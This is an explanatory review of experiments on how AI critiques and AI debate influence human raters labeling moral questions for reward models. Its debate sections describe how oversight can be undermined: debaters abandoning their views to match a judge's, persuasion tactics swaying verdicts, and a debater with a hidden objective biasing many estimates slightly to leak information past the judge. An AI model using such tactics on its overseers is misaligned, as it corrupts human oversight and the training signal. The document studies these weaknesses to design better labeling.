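A week before, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who liked AI more overlooked more errors and were less accurate overall. Skeptical participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed about as well as those who liked AI. This suggests that ordinary recruiting will bring in raters who tend to accept suggestions.

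The researchers didn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the skeptics may explain their better performance. The difference did remain after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions caused raters to miss errors.

The experiment varied three features of the task:

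- **Bonus pay.** A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect on any measure.
- **Early mistakes.** Participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong did about as well afterwards as those whose first three were all right. Early evidence that the AI was unreliable didn't make them more careful, perhaps because three items were too few or because they judged each table afresh.
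- **Extra work for disagreeing.** Some participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer, so they missed more errors. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also rejected fewer correct values.

The last result applies directly to moral labeling, because an interface that asks raters to justify themselves only when they disagree with the model makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. The interface Park and colleagues used for moral ratings did this in a mild form, asking raters to reconfirm their score only when it differed from the model's. A team that wants reasons from its raters should ask for them whether or not the raters agree with the model.

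The type of error mattered most. Participants caught 82% of typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values from the wrong year or emissions category, which they could check against the table in front of them. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules printed at the bottom of the screen, such as when the AI misapplied a definition. Moral raters have a similar set of rules in the company's written policy, and they will probably find it harder to catch a comment that misapplies the policy than one that misquotes the reply.

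### When a rater and a model do better than either alone

The results of individual experiments like these depend on the task, the model and the people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences between these conditions as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

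On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23). The result depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better than people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
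|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one, for example, would also struggle to tell when the AI's suggestion is wrong.

Across all the experiments, neither explanations from the AI nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference. The effects varied widely, though, so explanations may have helped in some settings and hurt in others. Jain and colleagues' table shows how that can happen within a single experiment.

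In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data, and pooled 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants, a concern for labeling teams that rely on them. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory. They also warn that the agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Only a minority of the results included the AI's performance alone.

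The fact-checking study seems to have avoided the usual loss by dividing the work. The assistant decided the sentences it was confident about, and people decided the ones they judged more accurately than it did. With quoted evidence and majority voting, the combination was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone and 89.3% for the same division with unassisted raters. But the researchers chose the 62% cutoff for this division using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

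The meta-analyses can't settle whether a rater and a model label moral questions better together than either does alone, because they included only experiments whose researchers had a measure of good performance. If people are the authority on human values, they should be stronger than the model at moral rating, and the 2024 meta-analysis would then predict that the pair does better than either. The 2026 update gives this prediction less support, since pairs beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger but not when people were. The explanation proposed for the 2024 result, that people who are good at a task can recognize a bad suggestion, also fits moral questions badly. People can do that for birds because a bird belongs to one species or another. A rater may have every right to decide how much the mother's request matters and still be easy to talk out of her view, as the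 bridge dilemma showed.

### What "wrong" means for a moral comment

A comment on the dementia reply could be wrong in at least three ways, and the experiments cover them unequally.

The model's comment could state an invented fact, such as "A national medical association has ruled that families must never lie to a patient." The fact-checkers faced this kind of error, and CriticGPT made it when it reported bugs that weren't there. The fact-checking results suggest showing the rater the source and leaving out the model's conclusion. If the model has no source for the ruling, the rater will see that it is missing. Judging by the emissions experiment, though, raters will probably notice that a quotation doesn't match the comment more often than they notice that a genuine ruling doesn't apply to this family.

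The model's comment could raise an irrelevant flaw, such as "The reply doesn't suggest a support group for the family." The rater can confirm in seconds that this is true, but it has little to do with whether the advice is ethical. If she lowers her score because of it, she has made no factual mistake. The nearest case in the experiments is the emissions value that was real but came from the wrong year. Participants caught most of those errors because the screen showed exactly which year to look for, whereas an instruction to score "how ethical" a reply is doesn't specify which flaws count.

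The model's comment could also give a plausible reason too much weight, such as "She asked never to be lied to, and that settles the matter." Quoting the source doesn't help here, because the request really is in the user's message. Researchers can't count over-reliance either, because that requires items on which the assistant is known to be wrong. They can still measure how much the comments steer raters by having the model argue each side in turn, as Wang and colleagues did.

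The hiring study is the closest of these experiments to this third kind of error, although its AI gave no reasons. A rater could find each comment about honesty fair even if the model put honesty ahead of comfort in nearly all its comments. She would have to see the comments side by side to notice the pattern, and raters normally see them one at a time.

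## Does showing arguments on both sides protect the rater's judgment?

If a model keeps putting honesty ahead of comfort, a labeling team could have it argue for comfort as well. Under the dementia reply, the rater would then read one comment defending the lie and another attacking it. This is close to *debate*, a method AI safety researchers proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Debate assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

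The case for two-sided comments in moral rating depends on three premises:

- The rater sees the best reasons for each verdict.
- Neither comment carries the model's authority, so she has no verdict to defer to.
- When she weighs the comments against each other, the better case wins.

On factual questions, two-sided comments have reduced over-reliance, but they haven't worked better than showing the evidence alone. There are signs that two-sided comments on moral questions can still reflect the model's own leaning.

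### Two explanations instead of one

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers judge whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. The claims were hard because other crowdworkers had written them to fool people. One group saw only the claims. Other groups also saw Wikipedia passages, a GPT-3.5 explanation of whether the claim was true, two GPT-3.5 explanations supporting opposite answers, or both passages and a single explanation.

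GPT-3.5's single explanation reached the right answer on 78% of the claims. The table gives people's accuracy on those claims and on the rest.

| What people saw | Single explanation right | Single explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Two-sided explanations reduced the over-reliance. When the single explanation was wrong, people who read both sides did 21 points better than people who read only that one. But they did 14 points worse when it was right, because they no longer had an answer to adopt. On these figures, two-sided explanations give better results overall only if the assistant is right less than 60% of the time. They weren't significantly better than Wikipedia passages, whether the single explanation was right or wrong.

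In about 42% of cases, people said they decided by comparing how convincing the two sides were. In another 27%, they said they noticed that both explanations supported the same answer, because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for the false side as instructed. Some of the protection therefore came from this failure, and that part of the protection would disappear with a model that can write a fluent case for any answer.

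GPT-3.5 sometimes invented facts to support false claims. For example, it defended the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. He ranks fifth, but its explanation cited Wikipedia as ranking him third, which misled some people. Similarly, a model told to defend the dementia reply would have to either invent support for the claim that doctors always recommend the lie or not address it.

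*Confirmation bias* reports a similar pattern. In its experiment, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from a chatbot whose answer was right on three questions in four. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers, and they moved less toward the chatbot's answer. The average shift would take someone from 50% to about 74% confidence in that answer, compared with 83% for people who hadn't read the arguments.

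Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy (73% against 69%), and neither group beat the model's 75%. It helped on questions the model got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. It also made people's stated probabilities less accurate, probably because the other group deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, raters who saw two opposing outputs did no better than raters working alone.

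### Debate against a single advisor

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States who already had strong opinions about COVID-19, half mainstream and half skeptical, to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In others, the judge questioned a single GPT-4o advisor, which argued for the right answer half of the time.

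The paper reports that final accuracy was higher after a debate than after talking to the single advisor, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics. The judges also answered before each session, so we can see how much each format changed their accuracy.

| Judges' views | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Single advisor | 63.4% | 55.9% |
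| Skeptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Skeptical | Single advisor | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and skeptics. Among mainstream judges, debate beat the single advisor by 15.2 points, but roughly half of that gap came from the single advisor making them less accurate. The 4.7-point gap among skeptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

The single advisor was also a weak baseline for debate to beat. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the advisor argued for the wrong one. A critic that a company would use should be right much more than half of the time, so debate would probably show a smaller gain over it.

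The most recent evidence for debate comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their five experiments with people had 507 participants in total and covered scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. By design, about half of the participants in each experiment began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate experiment with a single advisor, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

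The starting accuracy of 41.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing because misconceptions led people to choose the false statement. Someone who dropped a misconception and then guessed would be right half the time, so more than half of the 16-point gain could have come from people giving up a wrong belief without learning which statement was right. Some of the gain may also have come from people reconsidering on their own, since no group answered twice without seeing AI arguments in between. Still, a final accuracy above 50% suggests that the true side had some advantage.

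The researchers also combined several people's answers by majority vote, much as labeling teams do. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

All of these questions had known correct answers. A debate could favor the true side because the side arguing for the wrong answer had to deny or distort something. In the dementia case, both sides can accept every fact about the mother and still disagree about the lie.

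### The reply already shows the model's side

*Confirmation bias* describes the ideal judge of a debate as someone with no prior opinion who doesn't know which side the model favors. A person rating chatbot replies can't be in that position, because the reply itself shows which side the chatbot favors. The rater reads a reply that advises a user to say that he is at work, then a comment for that advice and a comment against it. Even if the two comments are equally good, the chatbot's reply adds support to the one in favor.

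The wording of the comments can also reveal the model's own answer. When GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the false side of a claim, people learned which side it favored. That was useful because the question was factual and the model was usually right. If a model defended the lie in hesitant language and criticized it in forceful language, the rater would learn the model's verdict on a question she was supposed to judge for herself.

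### Presentation can beat the better case

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used detective stories to test whether the better case wins when one side argues more manipulatively. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. The researchers then had only one side's later speeches rewritten with one of four tactics: anchoring people on early information, using fallacies, using jargon or writing at greater length. In some debates the side accusing the real culprit used the tactic, and in others the side accusing the innocent suspect did.

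In this preregistered experiment, 369 people each judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant.

The 8.6-point effect would probably be smaller with ordinary comments, because the researchers kept only debates in which the tactic had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and moved none of them the other way. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which may be what persuaded people.

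Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used a tactic. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). People who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The researchers didn't assign anyone to focus on physical evidence, so this may just mean that careful readers did better. A rater deciding how much the mother's request should count has no physical evidence to rely on.

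### Models may argue better for the side they favor

The tactics in the detective debates were deliberate. It would be more worrying for moral labeling if a model told to argue both sides equally well were still more persuasive on the side it already favors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions without an answer key.

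They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and worked in three steps:

1. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.
2. They paired the models in debates of three turns each. In the main format, the two debaters wrote at the same time, and each model argued both sides of every question. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner after seeing the arguments in both orders.
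3. They turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a scale from chess that is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. Each model received one rating for debates in which it defended its own view and another for debates in which it argued against it.

All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own view. The same was true when a single model tried to persuade the judge without an opponent.

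The researchers then had GPT-5 compare arguments that a single model had written for opposite sides of a question, without telling GPT-5 which model wrote them or which side that model favored. GPT-5 consistently rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant, and those arguments also cited more evidence. So the models won more often when defending their own views, even though those arguments looked worse in direct comparison. Carro and colleagues suggest that models may write more elaborate arguments when defending a view they don't hold, as people sometimes do when lying, but they doubt whether the comparison applies to AI.

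A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question in about 78% to 86% of repeated trials, depending on the format, whichever models were arguing. The researchers take this as a sign that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. The debaters also shared some views, such as consistently putting the law first when obeying it conflicted with keeping a promise. If the judge shared those views, the side the debaters favored would win even if they argued for it no better than for the other side. Having every model argue both sides doesn't solve this problem when the models favor the same side.

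The implications for human raters depend on which explanation is right. If models write more persuasively for their own view, human raters will also be swayed toward that view, even when they see arguments on both sides. If the judge simply shared the debaters' views, we can learn little from the study about how the arguments would affect people. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is a further reason for caution, because debates that helped people had mixed effects on model judges.

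A labeling team can't safely use another model to check that its two comments are equally strong, because the same pair could seem to favor either side depending on the question. In this study, a model asked which side won tended to choose the side the writer favored, while a model asked which argument was clearer chose the other side.

The debaters were sometimes given a description of the judge and allowed to choose which side to defend. They then often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed likely to hold. A comment-writing model probably shouldn't see a rater's profile or past labels, since it could tailor its arguments to them. When the debaters took turns, the model judge favored whichever spoke second, whereas the people in the detective experiment tended to favor the first. Those people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke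 second. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so some of that gap may reflect which stories were harder. Randomizing which comment comes first would spread an order effect evenly over the two verdicts, but it wouldn't remove the effect from any single label.

### How a balanced layout could tilt the dementia rating

Suppose the model that writes the comments favors honesty, and the team asks it for one comment on each side of the dementia reply.

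| Side | Comment |
|---|---|
| For the reply | "Saying he is at work is a kindness. It may settle her for a while, and it can make a hard afternoon easier for everyone." |
| Against the reply | "She asked her family never to lie to her. She can't remember asking, so she can't release them from it, and only they can still honor it." |

The comments are about the same length, and neither invents a fact. But the comment against the reply is about this mother and explains why her illness might strengthen the request, while the comment in favor could apply to almost any white lie. A stronger comment in favor would be: "Each time she hears that he is dead, she grieves as if for the first time. Then she forgets what she was told but still feels the grief."

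A rater who sees only the weaker defense may conclude that the lie is hard to defend. She has no reason to look for a better defense, because the layout suggests that she has already read both sides. The slanted list has the same problem, but two-sided arguments look fairer.

Suppose raters working alone split evenly between this reply and "You're missing Dad. Tell me about him". If the two comments moved them toward the second reply by 8.6 percentage points, as the tactics did in the detective debates, the reward gap would go from zero to ln(58.6/41.4), or about 0.35. One-sided advice would have produced a much larger gap on the bridge dilemma, about 1.21. So two-sided comments could steer raters much less than one-sided ones and still teach the reward model a preference that came from how the comments were written.

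On questions where models disagree, one remedy would be to have each side written by a model that favors it. Where they all lean the same way, as they did on the law and promises, people would need to write or at least strengthen the other side. Carro and colleagues suggest telling human judges about the persuasive advantage instead. That might help a little, but the fact-checkers who over-relied on their assistant had also seen warnings about it.

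### Accurate arguments can still favor one side

Checking that every statement in both comments is accurate isn't enough to solve the problem. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when a debate has to be truthful and ends in the correct verdict, the debaters can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiment with people.

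They give a debater two objectives. Φ measures how well it does the assigned task, such as winning the debate, and Ψ measures how well it achieves something else, such as revealing information on a matter outside the task. The debater chooses a strategy to

maximize E[Φ + λΨ], provided that E[Φ] ≥ γ

where E is the average outcome, λ is how much the other objective counts, and γ is the lowest task performance that the overseers accept. If only one strategy passes that threshold, the debater has no freedom. If many do, it can choose the one that best serves its other objective.

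Holland and colleagues apply this to a debate in which one debater makes a long series of probability estimates and an opponent can challenge any of them. The judge checks only a challenged estimate and accepts it if it is close enough, so the debater can shift every estimate slightly in a chosen direction with little risk of losing. Each shift reveals very little about the hidden matter, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they propose examining several rounds together for a consistent shift in one direction, which takes the judge more work.

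They measure how much information the debate conveys, not how persuasive it is. They also assume a debater with a hidden objective, but a comment-writing model could produce a similar pattern without one. If the model is better at expressing reasons based on honesty, every pair of comments could pass a fact-check while thousands of pairs leaned the same way, as the recommendations did in the hiring experiment.

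### What protection can mean when neither side is correct

In Si and colleagues' experiment, reading both sides protected people's judgment in a clear sense, because they were right more often on the claims that the single explanation had got wrong. There is no answer key for whether the lie wrongs the mother, so "the better case wins" can only mean that raters found one case better, perhaps because of what they value or because of how the model wrote it.

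A two-sided display can still protect a rater's judgment in a more modest sense. Her label should not depend on which side the model favored or which comment she read first, but she should be able to change it for reasons she would stand by, such as a fact she had missed or a consideration she cares about. By that standard, moving from 4 to 2 because she had overlooked the request does her judgment no harm. If she moves because the model defended the lie badly, the display has failed to protect her judgment, although she will probably feel that she weighed both sides.

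This standard assumes that the rater already has a view to protect. Many of the inconsistent raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' study seemed to be forming one on the spot. For such a rater, two good arguments may make her answer depend on whichever phrase she remembers, or they may prompt her to think seriously about the question for the first time.

Two-sided comments may also leave her less certain, as happened in *Confirmation bias*. Uncertainty was a drawback there because the questions had correct answers and the model was usually right. On a contested item, being unsure may be the most accurate thing she can report, but a scale from 1 to 5 gives her no way to report it. If she gives the reply a 3 because she is torn between the promise and the grief, the reward model learns the same thing as it would from a rater who thought the reply was mediocre.

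## Is it better to rate first and see the AI comment afterwards?

A labeling team has three main options for when a rater sees the comment on the dementia reply. With *comment first*, the rater reads the comment alongside the reply and gives one rating. With *rating first*, she rates the reply alone, reads the comment, and then keeps or changes her rating. With *comment on request*, she sees the reply and a button that opens the comment.

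| Order | Anchoring | Effort and cost | What the team has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment first | The comment can shape her first impression | One decision per item | One label that mixes her view with the model's |
| Rating first | The comment can't affect her first rating but can pull the revised one | Two decisions per item | Her unassisted label and her revised label |
| Comment on request | No pull on items where she doesn't ask | Depends on how often she asks | One label and a log of whether she asked |

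Rating first requires a second decision after the comment, but it gives the team a record of the rating before and after. Suppose a rater gives the reply a 4, reads in the comment that the mother asked her family never to lie to her, and changes the 4 to a 2. If the rater had seen the comment first, the team would see only the 2 and couldn't tell whether she would have given it without the comment. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a common research design of this kind, in which people make a prediction, state their confidence, read AI advice, and then predict and state their confidence again. Confidence is worth recording because a comment can leave a rating at 4 and still make the rater much less sure of it.

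If the comment suggests a score, the two ratings also show how much it counted:

weight of advice = (revised rating − first rating) / (suggested rating − first rating)

A rater who starts at 4, reads a suggested 2 and ends at 3 has moved half the distance to the suggestion, which is a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a similar measure averaged 0.51 for pathologists, so they ended up about halfway between their own assessment and the AI's. The AI influenced them more under time pressure, which most paid raters work under.

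Showing the AI comment first can also hide raters' doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying people for correct answers raised the rate with advice only to 7%.

Even if raters rate each item before seeing the AI's comment on it, comments on earlier items can still influence their first rating. The influence of Lyu and colleagues' chatbots, for example, was lasting.

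### Judging defendants before and after the AI

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders directly. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also assessed each case, correctly in the first two and wrongly in the third.

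One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other group gave their own judgment and then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. The table shows how many people were right about the third case.

| Step | AI first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 34.2% | 43.2% |

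The 29-point gap in the top row compares people who had seen the AI's mistake with people who hadn't, so it shows that the mistake did harm, not that judging first protects the final answer. After the people who judged first saw the wrong assessment, their accuracy fell by 23 points, and the remaining difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Of the 150 people, 92 got this step wrong. Only 25 accepted the mistake outright, and the other 67 settled on "medium", partway between the witnesses and the AI. A moral rater might likewise move from 4 to 3 after a bad comment without feeling that she had given in.

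In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases with clearer evidence, giving their own ratings of the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the witnesses in those cases pointed to innocence, people who had already seen the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 28.2 on average, compared with 18.1 for people who hadn't. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8, respectively. But when people confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, the share who got all three cases right was about the same whether they had seen the assessment first (29.5%) or judged first (31.3%).

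In the first experiment, when the AI was right, 63.2% of people who saw the AI comment first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. That advantage disappeared in the second experiment.

Rating first gives a team a cleaner first label, but the revised label seems almost as exposed to the model's mistakes as one given after seeing the comment. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first, with the AI as a second opinion, and that another person or a committee should review the disagreements. For moral labels, that reviewer would also have to decide without seeing the comment, because it could sway them too.

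If an interface fills in the model's score and asks the rater to confirm or change it, even the rater's first label is influenced by the model. Agudo and colleagues based their experiments on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. They cite reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend.

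### Making people think before they see the answer

Asking for a rating first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick judgments so that people think a case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance on AI.

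The analysis covered 199 American crowdworkers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In three forcing designs, they either chose before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table gives the share who picked the right ingredient.

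| Meals | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. It didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, probably because people also resisted some correct suggestions. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly either, so the experiment provides no evidence that rating first works better than a button or a short wait.

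When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The gains also went mostly to people who enjoy demanding thinking. That is a problem for a labeling team, because raters who dislike the extra step may do it carelessly. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across many kinds of tasks.

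A less demanding option is to show only part of the explanation and let the person work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that this reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions in experiments on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts.

A later trial with experts gave less support to answering first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customized GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnoses. Those who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups scored higher than doctors working without AI (75%). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second.

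The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so deferring to it seldom lowered their scores. If a team's critic is that reliable about facts, the team might reasonably show raters its factual comments before they rate. The trial doesn't support doing the same with comments about how much the mother's request should count, because nobody can score those.

### On request or by default

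In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that applies behavioral research to policy, compared requiring people to consult an AI before answering with letting them consult it on request. The study had 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States answer questions designed to trigger four well-known biases. One group had no AI, a second could click to consult a chatbot, and a third had to message the chatbot before answering. A fourth had to message a chatbot that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers.

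- *Sunk cost:* people stick with a paid hotel room when a better room is free.
- *Outcome bias:* people abandon the more reliable route to the airport after one missed flight.
- *Anchoring:* a random number pulls people's estimates of how many babies are born in the United States each day.
- *Decoy effect:* adding an inferior magazine subscription makes a similar but better one look more attractive.

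BIT asked each question in two versions and measured bias by the size of the gap between the answers. The figures below follow from its main regressions.

| Bias | No AI | On request | By default | Reflective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 points | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 points | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring | 24,000 births | 10,000 | about 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy effect | 10 points | 18 | 30 | 17 |

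AI by default significantly reduced the first three biases, while AI on request significantly reduced only anchoring. Both made the decoy effect worse. In BIT's own tests, the chatbot could recognize the decoy as a trick but still recommend the subscription it was meant to sell. The reflective chatbot didn't significantly reduce any of the four biases.

The reflective chatbot did affect moral judgments, however. In BIT's trolley dilemmas, the gap between approval of diverting the trolley and approval of pushing the man shrank from 71 points without AI to about 56 with the chatbot, mostly because more people approved of pushing. BIT suggests that the chatbot's questions led people to notice the similarity between the dilemmas and answer more consistently. But BIT also notes that a follower of Kant would see a real difference, because pushing the man uses him as a means. A labeling team shouldn't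 assume that asking raters questions without giving answers will leave their verdicts unchanged.

Uneven dropout makes these results less secure than the large sample suggests. Without AI, 94% of people finished the survey attentively, compared with 83% with AI on request, 70% with AI by default and 65% with the reflective chatbot. BIT warns that in the worst case this could shrink or reverse some effects. The dropout also reflects a greater burden on participants, since the median time rose from six minutes without AI to nearly ten with AI by default or the reflective chatbot, partly because people had to wait for the chatbot.

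Nobody in the trial answered alone before seeing the AI, so it can't be used to judge rating first. It does suggest that comments raters must ask for have weaker effects, good and bad, than comments shown by default. Making raters ask is also a problem in moral labeling, because a rater who has overlooked the mother's request doesn't know they have missed anything, and so has little reason to press the button.

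### Noticing a bad comment and changing a label

In Dong, Lin and Lee's *EduPanel* (2026), 12 people with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's score and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had deliberately changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and they kept 26 of these errors for analysis.

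The experts disagreed with 44% of the AI's planted errors and 10% of its correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off.

The experts revised only 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Keeping a rating was usually the right response to a planted error, because an expert who spots a bad AI score has no reason to change her own. But an unchanged rating could come from a rater who rejected the comment for a good reason or from one who never read it. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking raters separately whether they agree with the comment, as Dong and colleagues did.

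Experts followed good AI advice about four times as often as bad advice. When the AI's score was correct, 16% of all ratings improved by moving toward the AI's view. Of the 312 ratings made beside a planted error, about 11 (4%) moved toward the error. The paper reports this second rate as 17% because it counts only the ratings that experts revised.

The experts also failed to flag more than half of the planted errors, but they seldom followed them. Having their own scores probably helped, and the researchers' instruction to "verify, don't copy" may have helped too. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first.

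When the AI's scores were unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw its comments. However, the person who set the reference scores had also read those comments. The improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against references built only from the experts' unassisted ratings. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the gain may have come from rating them a second time.

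### Defending the first verdict

A rater who has already given a score may defend it against a comment she would have accepted before scoring. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that unrequested advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts what a person already thinks. In *EduPanel*, the AI judge flagged a video that put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, a mistake all 12 experts had accepted. If experts routinely kept their first scores in such cases, the most useful comments would not change the ratings.

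Some evidence suggests that people stick to their first answer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Those who received advice stated a preference, discussed it with ChatGPT or another person, and then made their decision. Neither kind of conversation changed how much people gave. But everyone who had a conversation stated a preference first, so the result may be due more to the real money at stake than to commitment to that preference.

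Other results point the other way. About a third of the participants in the Japanese trolley experiment reversed their verdicts, even though the experimenter had just reminded them what they had said. The experts in *EduPanel* also changed their ratings in some cases. On 81% of the items where the AI was right, no expert revised a rating, which implies that about nine in ten ratings changed on the remaining 19%.

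Among the doctors in Everett and colleagues' study who saw the AI's view second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These doctors did worse on those decisions than the doctors who saw the AI first, possibly because they were committed to their initial answers. Those answers may also have influenced the AI, which read them before giving its own view. The researchers had instructed it to analyze the case independently, but in 48% of a sample of these cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI went first, its list matched a doctor's initial diagnoses that closely in 3% of cases.

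A labeling pipeline can easily have the same fault. If the AI critic's input includes a rater's score of 4, the critic may write a comment that supports a 4, and her unchanged label will then look like a considered judgment. A team can avoid this by generating the comment before she rates, or at least by keeping her rating out of the critic's input.

The rater's commitment to her first score is harder to remove. The team could ask her to list what she noticed about the reply, then show her the comment, and only then ask for a score. She would have no earlier score to defend, and her list would show whether she had already noticed the mother's request. But the team would no longer have a score she gave without the AI's help.

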